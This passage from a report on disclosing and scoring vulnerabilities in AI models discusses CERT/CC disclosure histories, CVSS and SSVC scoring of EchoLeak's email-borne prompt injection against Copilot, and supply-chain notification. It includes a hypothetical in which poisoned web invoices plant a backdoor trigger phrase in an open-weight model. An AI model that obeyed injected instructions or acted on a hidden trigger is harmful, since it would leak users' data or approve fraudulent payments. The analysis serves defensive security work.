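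Retraining or fine-tuning a model for another purpose can undo an earlier repair, because it can change the parameters that made the repair work. If a model has had 200 repairs, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing after an update, the chance that at least one old fault returns is 87%. Developers can save the attacks that exploited past faults and run them all again before each release, as software companies do with old bugs. These tests will catch an attack that works again exactly as before, but may miss a variant.

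### Hosted models and open weights

If a model runs only on its owner's servers, the owner can replace it for everyone at once. Users don't need to install anything or even know there was a flaw. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes this arrangement for ordinary online services, where the vendor is also the deployer (the party that puts the fix into use). In the older arrangement, the vendor releases a fix, and the people who run the software have to hear about it and install it.

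The owner of a hosted model also has more options. It can quickly add a filter, suspend an attacker's account, or return to an earlier version if the new one is worse. But users can't keep a version they have tested unless the owner offers it, and they can't inspect the repair. If the owner adapts copies of the model for individual customers, it has to repair those too.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. It can publish a better version and delete the old file from its own page, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work. Others may have fine-tuned the model and published the result. They can't simply add the repair to their version, as they might patch a shared software library, and usually have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new model and test it again. Finding these derivatives to warn their users is also difficult.

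How much the old copies matter depends on who benefits from the flaw. A company that runs an open-weight assistant has good reason to install the better version, because it doesn't want strangers to steal its email through a prompt injection, but someone who wants a model to write forbidden text has reason to keep the old one. He can also run the weights without the filter the developer recommends, so the filter protects only the people who choose to use it. If the weights contain somebody's medical details, the developer can stop distributing them but can't retrieve the details from anyone who already has a copy.

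Open weights also have an advantage, because a company can test the model as thoroughly as it likes, repair it without waiting for the developer, and keep the repaired version for as long as it works. A hosted model is easier to repair only if its owner is willing to repair it. In either case, CERT/CC considers disclosure unfinished until the fix is deployed, because a fix protects few people if users never hear about it.

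### Six events in the life of a vulnerability

The SEI has a formal way to judge whether a disclosure went well, and it depends heavily on there being a fix. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, noted that coordinated disclosure had few measures of success. They built one from the order in which six events happen:

- Vendor awareness (V): the vendor learns of the vulnerability, by whatever route.
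- Fix ready (F): the vendor has a fix that could go into use, whether or not it has released it.
- Fix deployed (D): the fix is in use on the vulnerable systems.
- Public awareness (P): the public learns of the vulnerability.
- Public exploit (X): someone publishes a way to exploit it in enough detail for others to repeat.
- Attacks observed (A): there is evidence that somebody has used it in an attack.

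Six events can happen in 720 orders. A vendor has to know of a vulnerability before it can prepare a fix, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can deploy it, which leaves 120 orders. Householder and Spring also assume that the vendor learns of the vulnerability before the public does or immediately afterwards, and that a published exploit immediately makes the public aware if it wasn't already. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists the 70 orders, or histories, that remain.

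CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* states twelve preferences for ranking possible histories. Nine are that vendor awareness, a ready fix and a deployed fix should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. Two more are that public awareness should come before a public exploit and before attacks. The last is that a public exploit should come before attacks, because attackers have a greater advantage if they are already using an exploit that defenders haven't seen. This doesn't mean that people should publish exploits.

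The best history, V, F, D, P, X, A, satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst, A, X, P, V, F, D, satisfies none. If every event that could come next were always equally likely, the worst history would occur once in 12 cases and the best once in 384. So if a coordinator's cases often come close to the best history, the coordinator's work is probably part of the reason.

EchoLeak went well by this standard, because Microsoft fixed Copilot before the public knew about the flaw and there was no evidence of attacks. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* describes fixes as rarely deployed before the public knows about a flaw, because users usually have to install them. The owner of a hosted model can deploy a fix as soon as it has one.

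### If no fix is ever ready

All 70 of Householder and Spring's histories include a fix. The consequences of leaving it out are inferred from their rules, not taken from their published results.

Without a ready fix (F), no fix can be deployed (D), and the same rules allow 12 histories of the four remaining events. Six of the twelve preferences require a ready or deployed fix to come before something else, so nobody can satisfy them. A coordinator can at best achieve V, P, X, A, which scores six out of twelve. Skill also becomes harder to distinguish from luck. At random, the worst of the 12 histories would occur once in 12 cases and the best once in 24, so the worst is twice as likely as the best, rather than 32 times as likely.

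Without a fix, the case also has no proper end. In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) describes 32 possible states of a disclosure case and writes that most people count a disclosure as successful if it closes with the fix deployed, the public informed, and no public exploit or attacks. A case with no fix can reach only 16 of those states, and the successful one isn't among them.

A coordinator could have done little to improve the order of events for VU#425163. The flaw was already public, and the note itself recommended software libraries that contain working attacks so that developers could test their models.

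This affects how long to keep a flaw secret. CERT/CC prefers that a flaw be fixed before the public learns of it because "the public can take no action until a fix is ready". That is a good reason to wait a few months for a patch but a poor one to wait for a patch that may never come, particularly if users could meanwhile take away an assistant's permission to send email. Lohn and Hoffman similarly write that more attention to mitigations would help justify disclosing flaws that have no patch.

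One way to keep the model is to replace "fix" with "mitigation" in both F and D. The model would still have 70 histories and twelve preferences, and coordinators would again have a goal. But a deployed mitigation doesn't end the danger, so a perfect score would no longer mean that users were safe.

### If a fix comes in degrees

In the model, a fix is either ready or not. The filters that reduced successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% don't fit either category well. A coordinator could choose a threshold in advance and count a fix as ready when the attack success rate in an agreed test falls below it. These filters would qualify with a threshold of 5% but not 1%. This too is an inference, but CERT/CC's *Limitations and Future Work* suggests something similar for deployment, since no organisation updates all its computers at the same moment. An organisation might, for example, aim to patch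 80% of its vulnerable systems within a set time.

The two thresholds can be misleading together. Suppose that many companies run the same open-weight model, and 80% of them add filters as good as those in the test. The average success rate across all the companies would be

$$0.8\times 4.4\%+0.2\times 86\%\approx 21\%.$$

Both events would count as having happened, even though an attacker who can tell which companies have no filter would still succeed against them 86% of the time. Householder partly addresses this by recording separately for each deployer whether the fix is in place, so companies without filters would still show up as unprotected.

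A threshold doesn't solve the problem of repairs that stop working. Every step in the model is irreversible, because it marks an event that has already happened. With a trained model, a new attack can bring the success rate back above the threshold, or an update can undo the repair, so a fix that was ready in March may no longer work in June. If the model allowed steps backwards, a case could repeat the same steps indefinitely, and there would be no fixed number of histories to rank.

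If a coordinator opens a new case whenever a new attack gets past a repair, each case has an end and the coordinator can still score its history. Under the CVE rules, such a flaw would probably get a new identifier too. But a vendor that blocks one phrasing after another could then collect a long series of excellent scores while its model remained about as easy to jailbreak as before, so the coordinator would also need to record how often the same weakness comes back.

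## How should the severity of a machine-learning flaw be scored?

Few organisations can fix every vulnerability they know about, so they have to decide which to deal with first, and most start with the CVSS score. VU#425163, CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent, shows a score of 0, but Spring and colleagues calculated its score as 10.0, the highest possible.

CERT/CC left every metric blank in a form for version 2 of CVSS, which gives a score of 0, so the 0 isn't a judgement of the flaw's severity. Still, anyone who sorted CERT/CC's notes by severity would find this one at the bottom, among flaws that do no harm. The 10.0 is a real calculation, but it has a problem too.

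### How CVSS 3.1 gets to 10.0

A base score in CVSS 3.1 depends on eight choices. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The remaining one, scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the component that has the flaw. Scorers are supposed to assume the "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues chose these values:

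| Metric | Options | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Physical, local, adjacent, network | Network | In some uses an attacker can force the error remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Low | Attackers can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | None | An attacker can submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | None, required | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
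| Scope | Unchanged, changed | Changed | Fooling the model changes what the car or robot around it does |
| Confidentiality | None, low, high | None | Left aside |
| Integrity | None, low, high | High | The model gives wrong answers |
| Availability | None, low, high | High | A misled car could crash |

Each choice has a fixed weight, such as 0.85 for a network attack and 0.56 for a high impact. With the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the exploitability part is

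$$E=8.22\times 0.85\times 0.77\times 0.85\times 0.85\approx 3.89.$$

For the damage, the scorer first combines the three impacts into $B=1-(1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56)\approx 0.806$. With a changed scope, the impact part is then

$$I=7.52\,(B-0.029)-3.25\,(B-0.02)^{15}\approx 5.76.$$

The score is 1.08 times the sum of the two parts, which is about 10.4, and CVSS caps it at 10.0.

Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They couldn't tell whether the flaw was that severe or CVSS was unsuited to it. They suspected the problem was CVSS, because people who work with industrial control systems, medical devices and robots had already complained that it didn't fit their fields.

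### A worst case that no product may have

The word "reasonable" is hard to apply to gradient descent. A web server has a limited range of uses, so a scorer can imagine a bad but realistic one, but developers can use gradient descent in almost anything. Spring and colleagues based the network attack vector on systems that an attacker can reach remotely, and the high availability impact on a car that crashes. A single product could have both properties, but many have only one.

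The table below shows how much the score depends on the product. The first row comes from Spring and colleagues, and the others are illustrations calculated with the same formulas.

| System | Main differences from the first row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent in general | None | 10.0 |
| Online speech recognition | Scope unchanged, no availability impact | 7.5 |
| Driver assistance, stickers on the road | Attack vector "physical" | 7.3 |
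| Driver assistance, stickers on the road | Attack vector "adjacent" | 9.3 |
| Tagging of holiday photographs | High complexity, scope unchanged, low integrity impact, no availability impact | 3.7 |

In the last row, an attacker gets a website to label a picture of a dog as a cat. The full vector (shorthand for the eight choices) is AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N. Exploitability is about 2.22 and impact is $6.42\times 0.22\approx 1.41$, and CVSS rounds the sum of 3.63 up to 3.7. The model may have the same weakness as the one in the car, and its developers may have trained it with the same algorithm.

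The two rows for driver assistance describe the same attack. CVSS reserves "physical" for attackers who touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, but the stickers are on the road, not on the car. "Adjacent" is for attackers on a shared network or within radio range. Neither fits an attack through a camera pointed at a public road, so the scorer has to choose the closer of two poor fits, and the choice changes the score by two points.

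The 10.0 can reasonably be defended as a worst-case score. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, faces a similar problem with software libraries, since the same library may be used in a game or in a hospital. It advises scoring the library for a reasonable worst case, then separately scoring each product that contains it. By this reasoning, 10.0 is only the starting score for gradient descent, and the photo website should replace it with 3.7. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* likewise describes base scores as a worst case that is independent of any particular system, and strongly recommends that organisations adjust them for current threats and their own environment.

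That would work if everyone did it, but the person who runs the photo website has to know that the site uses a neural network, understand the flaw well enough to change four of the eight choices, and have the time. Many organisations use the base score unchanged. Spring and colleagues acknowledged that nobody is supposed to set priorities from a base score alone, but said that many treat it as an important factor.

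They also expected most identifiers for trained models to score above 9.0. The few real cases involving particular products don't support this. Apple's Face ID flaw scored 6.8, and Proofpoint scored the flaw in its spam filter at 3.7. In both cases the scorer knew what the model was for, so didn't have to imagine it being used in a car.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, released in November 2023, replaces scope with separate impact metrics for the vulnerable system and for any systems affected after it. A scorer can now record the model's wrong answer separately from the car's crash, which is easier to check than a single scope value of "changed".

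The new version also has a metric for attack requirements, the conditions in the target's setup that must hold for the attack to work. The T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector might qualify, since it works only at certain distances and angles. There is still no metric for how often an attack succeeds. A shirt that worked in half of all frames and one that worked in 5% could easily get the same score.

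In version 4.0, the supplier can note that a flaw may injure people by using one of the supplemental metrics, which FIRST (2023) says do not modify the final score. A car maker can therefore warn everybody that a flaw is dangerous without changing the score that most of them will look at. Operators can make the risk of injury count towards the score for their own systems by using the environmental metrics.

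The new names for scores may do more good than the new metrics. A score based only on the base metrics is now called CVSS-B, and one that also includes threats and environment is called CVSS-BTE, so a reader who sees "CVSS-B 10.0" at least knows that nobody has adjusted it for either.

None of this solves the problem with algorithms. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification still describes base metrics as constant over time and across user environments. That is roughly true for a buffer overflow in a particular web server, but for gradient descent, almost every choice in the table depends on where the model is deployed.

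### Two scores for EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft's Copilot send out a company's data, affected one product with an obvious purpose. It should be easier to score than gradient descent, yet it has two published scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) repeats that figure and marks a version 4.0 score as pending. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high), which apparently comes from NVD's own analysts.

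Everyone agreed that the attacker could work over the network without an account and read highly confidential data. But Microsoft also recorded a changed scope and a low impact on integrity, and the lower score includes neither. The changed scope alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the integrity impact accounts for the rest of the difference.

The disagreement about scope is hard to settle. Copilot is built to read mail and documents stored in other systems, and it had permission to read the data that leaked. If everything Copilot may read counts as part of Copilot, the flaw affected nothing outside the vulnerable component, but if the mailbox is a separate system with its own rules, the damage clearly spread beyond Copilot. Any assistant that fetches data from other systems will raise the same question.

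Microsoft's other choices are also debatable. Its vector sets user interaction to "none", although someone had to ask Copilot a question before it retrieved the attacker's email, and attack complexity to "low", although the attack chained several bypasses. Both choices can be defended, since people normally use Copilot by asking it questions and the bypasses would work again once somebody had found them. But a scorer who agreed with Microsoft on every fact about the attack could choose "required" and "high" instead, which would lower the score from 9.3 to 6.9, or to 5.3 with the narrower view of scope and integrity. Version 4.0 would help a little because it distinguishes passive interaction, such as ordinary use of a product, from active interaction.

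Similar flaws in Copilot show the same split. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another command injection that discloses information, with the same vector and 9.3 score that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. The flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), which affects Copilot's business chat, scored 7.5 with an unchanged scope. The summary in *CVE-2025-53787* is empty, so an outsider can't tell whether the two flaws really differed in scope or different people scored them.

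Some organisations supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers eighteen months earlier. People may still try the attack, and the publicity around EchoLeak may have raised the estimate, but Copilot customers can do nothing useful with it.

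### Fifty-six attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, tested CVSS on a larger scale. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight for each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, and the researchers checked the reasoning and averaged the results.

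They found that only attack complexity varied much among the 56 attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of them, and most needed no user interaction. Attacks of the same type usually harmed the same one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing scoring systems can't distinguish well enough between attacks on language models, and called for new systems that include factors such as how often an attack succeeds.

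The missing success rates are a real gap, but low variation is weak evidence that a scale is faulty. If 55 attacks do come over the network, all 55 should be scored "network". The attacks were also not tied to any product. Nobody had specified what the language model could reach or whose data it held, so the choices that depend on those details would be expected to vary little.

The total scores vary more than the conclusion suggests. The eight poisoning attacks range from 5.3 to 9.3. The eight jailbreaks that don't need access to the model's internals have printed scores from 5.4 to 8.2, but three of these don't match the vectors beside them. The vector for the attack scored 5.4 gives 3.7, and the vectors for two attacks scored 7.2 give 5.8. Perhaps the printed scores are averages of what the three AI systems proposed. If the vectors are right, the jailbreak scores range from 3.7 to 8.2.

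Using AI systems as scorers is another reason to doubt the scores. GPT-4o at first rated one group of jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, and changed its answer when the researchers asked a leading question about integrity. Llama counted the attacker's own typing as "user interaction". As a check, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the systems score nine older vulnerabilities that already had official values. The CVSS results matched exactly for seven of the nine, though the official scores may well have been in the systems' training data. The SSVC results matched exactly for one. The researchers attributed some of the differences to changes since the official assessment, such as attacks that had died out.

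### Scales made for AI

OWASP, which publishes the Top 10 list of web risks, has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. A 2025 version averaged the flaw's CVSS score with a second score for the agent, based on features such as its autonomy and access to tools, then multiplied the result by a threat factor. This restores some of the context that a base score lacks. Oddly, though, taking the agent's autonomy into account this way can make a flaw look less severe. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3, in an agent whose second score is 5, gets 7.15 before the multiplication. AIVSS also needs a CVSS score to start from, so the disagreement over EchoLeak's scope would still affect its AIVSS score, though averaging would halve the effect.

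Microsoft sorts AI flaws into severity classes according to what the attacker achieves. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and one class lower if the victim has to click. These classes are less precise than a numerical score but more stable. The two Copilot flaws that scored 9.3 and 7.5 were both "critical" on Microsoft's scale. Such classes suit a company that knows its products and has to decide which reports to handle first. They would be little use for gradient descent, because the class depends on whose data the product holds.

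### Decisions instead of numbers

Spring and colleagues recommended using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) instead of CVSS for machine learning. Spring was also the lead author of SSVC, so they weren't neutral, and they didn't work through an example.

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes SSVC as a way to rate a vulnerability by its risk to a particular stakeholder. The user answers a few questions, called decision points, each with two to four possible answers. A published table then gives an action for every combination of answers. The method involves no arithmetic, and people with different jobs use different tables.

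| Role | Decision | Decision points | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How soon to create a patch | Exploitation, utility to the attacker, technical impact, public safety impact | Defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle, immediate |
| Deployer | How soon to apply a patch or mitigation | Exploitation, system exposure, whether attacks can be automated, human impact | Defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle, immediate |
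| Coordinator | Whether to take on a report | Whether the report is public, whether anyone has contacted the supplier, credibility, number of suppliers, their engagement, utility, public safety impact | Decline, track, coordinate |

For a deployer, "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" can mean stopping normal operations. CERT/CC explains that coordinators separately decide whether to publish.

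This approach is attractive for machine learning because nobody has to imagine every possible use of an algorithm. The photo website and a company that runs a fleet of cars each assess the flaw for their own use.

### A photo tagger and a car

Suppose both use an image classifier that an attacker can fool with an altered picture. The answers below are illustrative, but the actions come from the table in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*.

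Exploitation has the same value for the website and the car. Anyone can download software for attacking image classifiers, and CERT/CC counts a well-known method as a public proof of concept, even without evidence of real attacks. Exposure is "open" for the website if anyone can upload a picture to it, and arguably also for a car on a public road. Attacks on the website may be automatable, since a script could produce and upload the pictures. Attacking the car requires somebody to put stickers on a road, and CISA's *SSVC Calculator* lists the need for human direction for each target as a reason to answer "no" when asked whether an attack is automatable.

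Human impact combines danger to people with harm to the organisation's work. It is low for a mislabelled photograph. For the car, it is high if a crash could kill one person and very high if it could kill several.

| System | Exposure | Automatable | Human impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo tagger, private collection | Small | No | Low | Defer |
| Photo tagger, public website | Open | No | Low | Scheduled |
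| Photo tagger, public website | Open | Yes | Low | Scheduled |
| Car, one possible death | Open | No | High | Scheduled |
| Car, several possible deaths | Open | No | Very high | Out-of-cycle |
| Car, several possible deaths, access restricted | Controlled | No | Very high | Scheduled |

Three of the four answers now depend on the product, which is an improvement on CVSS. The outcome is less impressive, because a public photo website and a car that might kill somebody can both get "scheduled", even though their CVSS scores in the earlier example were 3.7 and at least 7.3.

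These results are largely due to the weight the table gives to evidence of real attacks. If criminals started putting stickers on roads, the car flaw that could kill several people would move to "immediate" and the one that could kill one person to "out-of-cycle". The website flaw without automated attacks would stay at "scheduled". Waiting for evidence makes sense for a busy security team, but a fleet operator may want to act before there is a crash. CERT/CC offers the table as an example and encourages users to adapt it, so the operator could change those rows.

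The supplier's table separates the two cases better. If the attack is laborious and allows only partial control, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* gives the maker of the photo tagger "scheduled". The car maker gets "out-of-cycle" with the same answers but a significant risk to public safety, and "immediate" if it judges that the attacker gains total control of the software.

### The coordinator's turn

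A researcher now posts the attack online and reports it to CERT/CC without having contacted any manufacturer. According to its *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, CERT/CC declines reports that are already public or for which nobody has contacted a supplier. It makes an exception when there are several suppliers, the impact on public safety is significant, and the exploit is "super effective", meaning that attackers can automate it and that each target holds a lot of what they want.

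Under its own table, CERT/CC would decline the report on the photo tagger because it doesn't meet the safety condition. The stickers, a published way to make cars change lanes, meet the conditions on safety and suppliers if several manufacturers use similar models. But the attacker has to place them by hand, so the exploit can't be "super effective", and CERT/CC would decline this report too.

This is more defensible than it sounds, because the manufacturers can read the publication as easily as CERT/CC can, and a coordinator is most useful while a flaw is secret. But it poorly suits academic attacks on models, because researchers usually publish them before telling any vendor.

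CERT/CC acted on VU#425163 by publishing the note, which SSVC counts as a form of "coordinate". Under the current table, it could justify this only by rating the flaw "super effective". To do so, it would have to combine automation from online systems, danger from cars, and valuable targets from a third source. A coordinator handling a flaw in an algorithm would therefore need the same worst-case reasoning that produced the 10.0 score.

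The table is also flawed because it gives "coordinate" for reports that aren't credible if they meet the three conditions, although CERT/CC says it will decline such reports. An analyst might well need to know whether to decline or coordinate when a report describes an attack that works once in fifty attempts and that nobody has managed to reproduce.

### Where the decision points get vague

SSVC allows for chance in one place. It rates technical impact as only partial if an exploit gives the attacker "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control". CERT/CC sets no threshold for "importantly low", and no decision point directly covers the number of tries an attacker gets, which matters as much as the success rate.

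"Total control" is also unclear for a model. An attacker who can choose the label of any picture controls all of a classifier's output, which could count as total control, but can't make the classifier delete a file. In the supplier's table, whether the control counts as total can determine whether the supplier takes staff off other projects or draws on every available resource.

Exploitation has the opposite problem, because its value hardly ever varies. If a well-known method counts as a proof of concept, nearly every image classifier rates "proof of concept" rather than "none" on the day it is released. In the study of 56 attacks on language models, 53 had a proof of concept. A rating of "active" requires reliable, observable evidence of real attacks, which is hard to get for a model that also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it.

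A mitigation can lower exposure from "open" to "controlled", which in the example moved the car from "out-of-cycle" to "scheduled". But CERT/CC requires that a mitigation reliably interrupt the attack and that defenders be able to detect the attack quickly enough to respond. A firewall rule that blocks a port can meet this standard, but a filter that misses some adversarial pictures probably does not. An operator who counts such a filter as a mitigation anyway can wait longer to act.

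SSVC works surprisingly well for deployers when there is no patch. CERT/CC tells them to mitigate the vulnerability, for instance by shutting down a service, or to accept the risk. If a mitigation lowers the priority to "defer", they may not need the patch when it is released. Suppliers are in a harder position, because "immediate" means developing and releasing a fix as quickly as possible, and for adversarial examples that could occupy a company's best engineers for years. Only a remediation finishes the deployer's analysis, so the analysis of a flaw that nobody can remove stays open for as long as the model is in use.

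### SSVC on real AI flaws

CERT/CC reports that it tested the draft decision trees by having each analyst take each vulnerability through the tree for each type of stakeholder and record the branches they chose. This tested whether people could use the trees on conventional software, and CERT/CC afterwards removed one of the supplier's decision points.

For AI, the study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan comes closest to an evaluation. They used the supplier's tree, taking the role of the attacked language model's developer. Of 24 attacks involving poisoning, membership inference or jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, 19 were rated "immediate" and five "scheduled", so a developer would still have to decide which of the 19 to address first. Most of these ratings depended on assuming that the model held valuable information and that the attack endangered the public, which isn't true of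 every language model. The results are a rough guide at best, because the AI scorers had fully matched the official SSVC values in only one of nine trial cases.

CISA routinely applies SSVC to new CVE records, including some for AI. CISA (2022) describes the agency's own version, which has five decision points: exploitation, technical impact, whether attacks can be automated, how much essential work depends on the product, and the effect on public well-being. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the record for EchoLeak gained values for three of these about half an hour after its description appeared: no known exploitation, automatable, and partial technical impact. The other two depend on the organisation that uses Copilot.

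With those three values in the SEI's supplier table, and no danger to the public, Microsoft's action would have been "scheduled", meaning a fix within regular maintenance. That is much less urgent than a 9.3 usually suggests, but closer to what happened, since Microsoft finished the patch about four months after Aim Labs first contacted it. However, SSVC counts financial harm as a safety impact, so an analyst who thought that stolen documents could ruin a customer would have reached "out-of-cycle". Microsoft's customers did not have to make this decision, because Microsoft had already applied the fix for them.

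## Who must be notified when many products share a model?

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every Copilot customer at once because it ran Copilot on its own servers. But people alter copies of open-weight models and build them into products the original developers have never heard of. If somebody finds a flaw in such a model, working out whom to notify can be as hard as working out what to change.

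The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the AI supply chain into data, infrastructure, models and applications. Dividing the chain by who controls each step is more useful for notification, because those people would have to act.

### One flaw, seven links

Suppose someone posts thousands of fake invoices on the web, each with the same odd phrase and a note saying the invoice is genuine. A dataset maker collects them along with much other text, and a developer trains an open-weight language model on the dataset. A fine-tuner adapts the model to German accounts, and a hosting platform distributes both versions. A software company builds the German version into a program that checks invoices. A hospital buys the program, and a clerk there pays whatever it approves. A fraudster who puts the phrase in a false invoice will get paid.

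| Link | What it can change | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Remove the fake invoices from the next release | Who trained on the old one |
| Base-model developer | Retrain on clean data and publish new weights | That the data was poisoned, and who has the old weights |
| Fine-tuner | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights | Whether the flaw survived the first fine-tuning |
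| Hosting platform | Put a warning on the model's page or remove the file | What people did with copies they downloaded |
| Application builder | Change the model, or limit what the program can approve | Where the German model came from |
| Deploying organisation | Require a second approval, or stop using the program | That the program contains a language model |
| User | Check suspicious invoices by hand | That there is anything to check for |

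The developer and the hospital probably don't know about each other. The developer can remove the cause but may need months to find the fake invoices and retrain the model. The hospital can't do that, but by tomorrow it could require a second approval for large payments.

The chain also branches. If 50 people publish fine-tuned versions of the model, 20 products use each version and ten organisations use each product, the flaw could reach 1,000 products and 10,000 organisations. These numbers are illustrative, but even a few branches at each step make the list too long for any developer to draw up from memory.

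Not everyone on that list would be vulnerable. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so perhaps only 30 of the 50 versions still respond to the phrase. A company can usually find out whether it has a bug from an ordinary software library by checking the version number. But a company that knows its model descends from the flawed one still has to test it, and it can't do that without the phrase.

Lohn and Hoffman recommend that disclosures of machine-learning flaws include working exploits because many of these systems are tailored to their users. They also think disclosures should be aimed more at users and less at vendors. That suits the hospital, which has the quickest remedy, but an exploit sent to 10,000 organisations won't stay secret for long.

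### Why nobody has the list

VU#425163 was the extreme case because, as Spring and colleagues found, nobody owned gradient descent or had a list of the products that used it, and vendors might refuse to say whether their products did.

An open-weight model is an easier case because its publisher can receive the report. But if the model is a free download, the publisher has no customer records and no contract that requires users to identify themselves. It may know how many times people have downloaded the model but not who runs it.

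Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. The 2016 draft of FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* calls a company that supplies a component an upstream vendor and a company that builds the component into something else a downstream vendor. It lists reasons that news fails to pass between them, including upstream vendors that don't know all their downstream users and downstream vendors that don't track the components in their products.

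One of its examples is OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library whose developers fixed a bug in June 2015 but recognised it as a vulnerability only in May 2016. Companies that had adopted the whole new release were safe eleven months before those that copied only the fixes with CVE identifiers. The same could easily happen with models. A developer might clean its data for other reasons, publish a better model and never realise that the old one had a backdoor. Fine-tuners who saw no reason to repeat their work on the new model would keep the backdoor, and nobody would know to notify them.

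FIRST recommends that downstream vendors stay close to the latest upstream release. This is good advice for a library, but following it is much more work for fine-tuners, so many will probably stay with the version that works.

### What an inventory would solve

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to the models, datasets and other AI components in a product. If the invoice program came with one, the hospital could look up the German model, see which base model it came from, and check both against published warnings without waiting for the developer to do so.

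Such a list is most useful after a warning is public. Before then, CERT/CC needs to know which companies to contact in confidence, and a list in the hospital's files doesn't help with that. Coordinators would need a directory they could search by component, but vendors who consider their choice of model a secret have good reason to stay out of it. Such a vendor could instead give its list only to a coordinator it trusted to keep it secret.

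The list also depends on what each supplier passes on. If the fine-tuner doesn't name the base model, the software company can't name it either. Very few developers could list every web page in their training data, so an entry for a dataset would normally give its name and version. That would be enough to identify models trained on the fake invoices if the dataset maker announced which versions contained them.

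By late 2025, official advice was that organisations should have these inventories. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) told them to require and maintain an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documentation, alongside a software bill of materials. The Coalition for Secure AI had already named tracking the origins of data and models as a key consideration. This advice is weak evidence of what organisations actually do, though, and it would hardly be necessary if suppliers routinely provided the inventories.

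Tools for tracing models on Hugging Face make the public part of the chain easier to see. In the example, an outsider in 2026 could probably trace the chain from the base model to the German one, but not from there to the invoice program, because the program's vendor doesn't publish its code.

Even if the hospital learns exactly which model it has, it might still have to rely on a second clerk. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* sorts the security problems that developers discuss into four themes and finds that problems with models and data often lack concrete solutions.

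### The lesson of Meltdown and Spectre

The best precedent for a flaw in a shared component comes from computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. This leaves traces in fast memory that an attacker can use to work out someone else's passwords or other data. The first three flaws of this kind were named Meltdown and Spectre. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018), then CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, explained to a US Senate committee what CERT/CC had learned from them.

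Researchers reported the flaws in June 2017. The vendors agreed on an embargo, a promise to keep a flaw secret until a set date. It lasted about six months, until the news came out on 3 January 2018, roughly a week early. CERT/CC was not involved until then.

Manion describes three rings of people to tell, starting with whoever can fix the most:

- The makers of the component, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm.
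- Companies whose products depend on it. Microsoft, Google and Apple had to change their operating systems because new processor code alone was not enough.
- Major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure, if the flaw affects them badly. Here they included the large cloud services, where many customers share a processor.

Manion considered the process reasonably successful, since competitors had cooperated and big providers protected many users at once. But he thought the vendors had put too much weight on preventing a leak. Many organisations learned of the flaws from the news and spent their time working out what the flaws meant, when they might have had more urgent problems. Some updates also did damage. One early Windows update let any user read protected memory and take full control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting.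 Manion attributed these failures to the technology's complexity and, in some cases, to a lack of time to prepare.

A warning scheduled shortly before publication can come too late if the vulnerability leaks. Microsoft had a programme that told qualified governments about vulnerabilities five days before publication. Meltdown and Spectre leaked six days before their planned publication, so on that schedule the governments would have heard a day after the public.

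The first ring fits the invoice flaw quite well, and includes the base-model developer and the dataset maker. Fine-tuners and application builders belong in the second ring, and the hosting platform and large users of the software in the third. Intel knew who made operating systems for its processors, but the developer of an open-weight model may not be able to identify most of the fine-tuners and application builders who use it. A message broad enough to reach them all would in effect be public.

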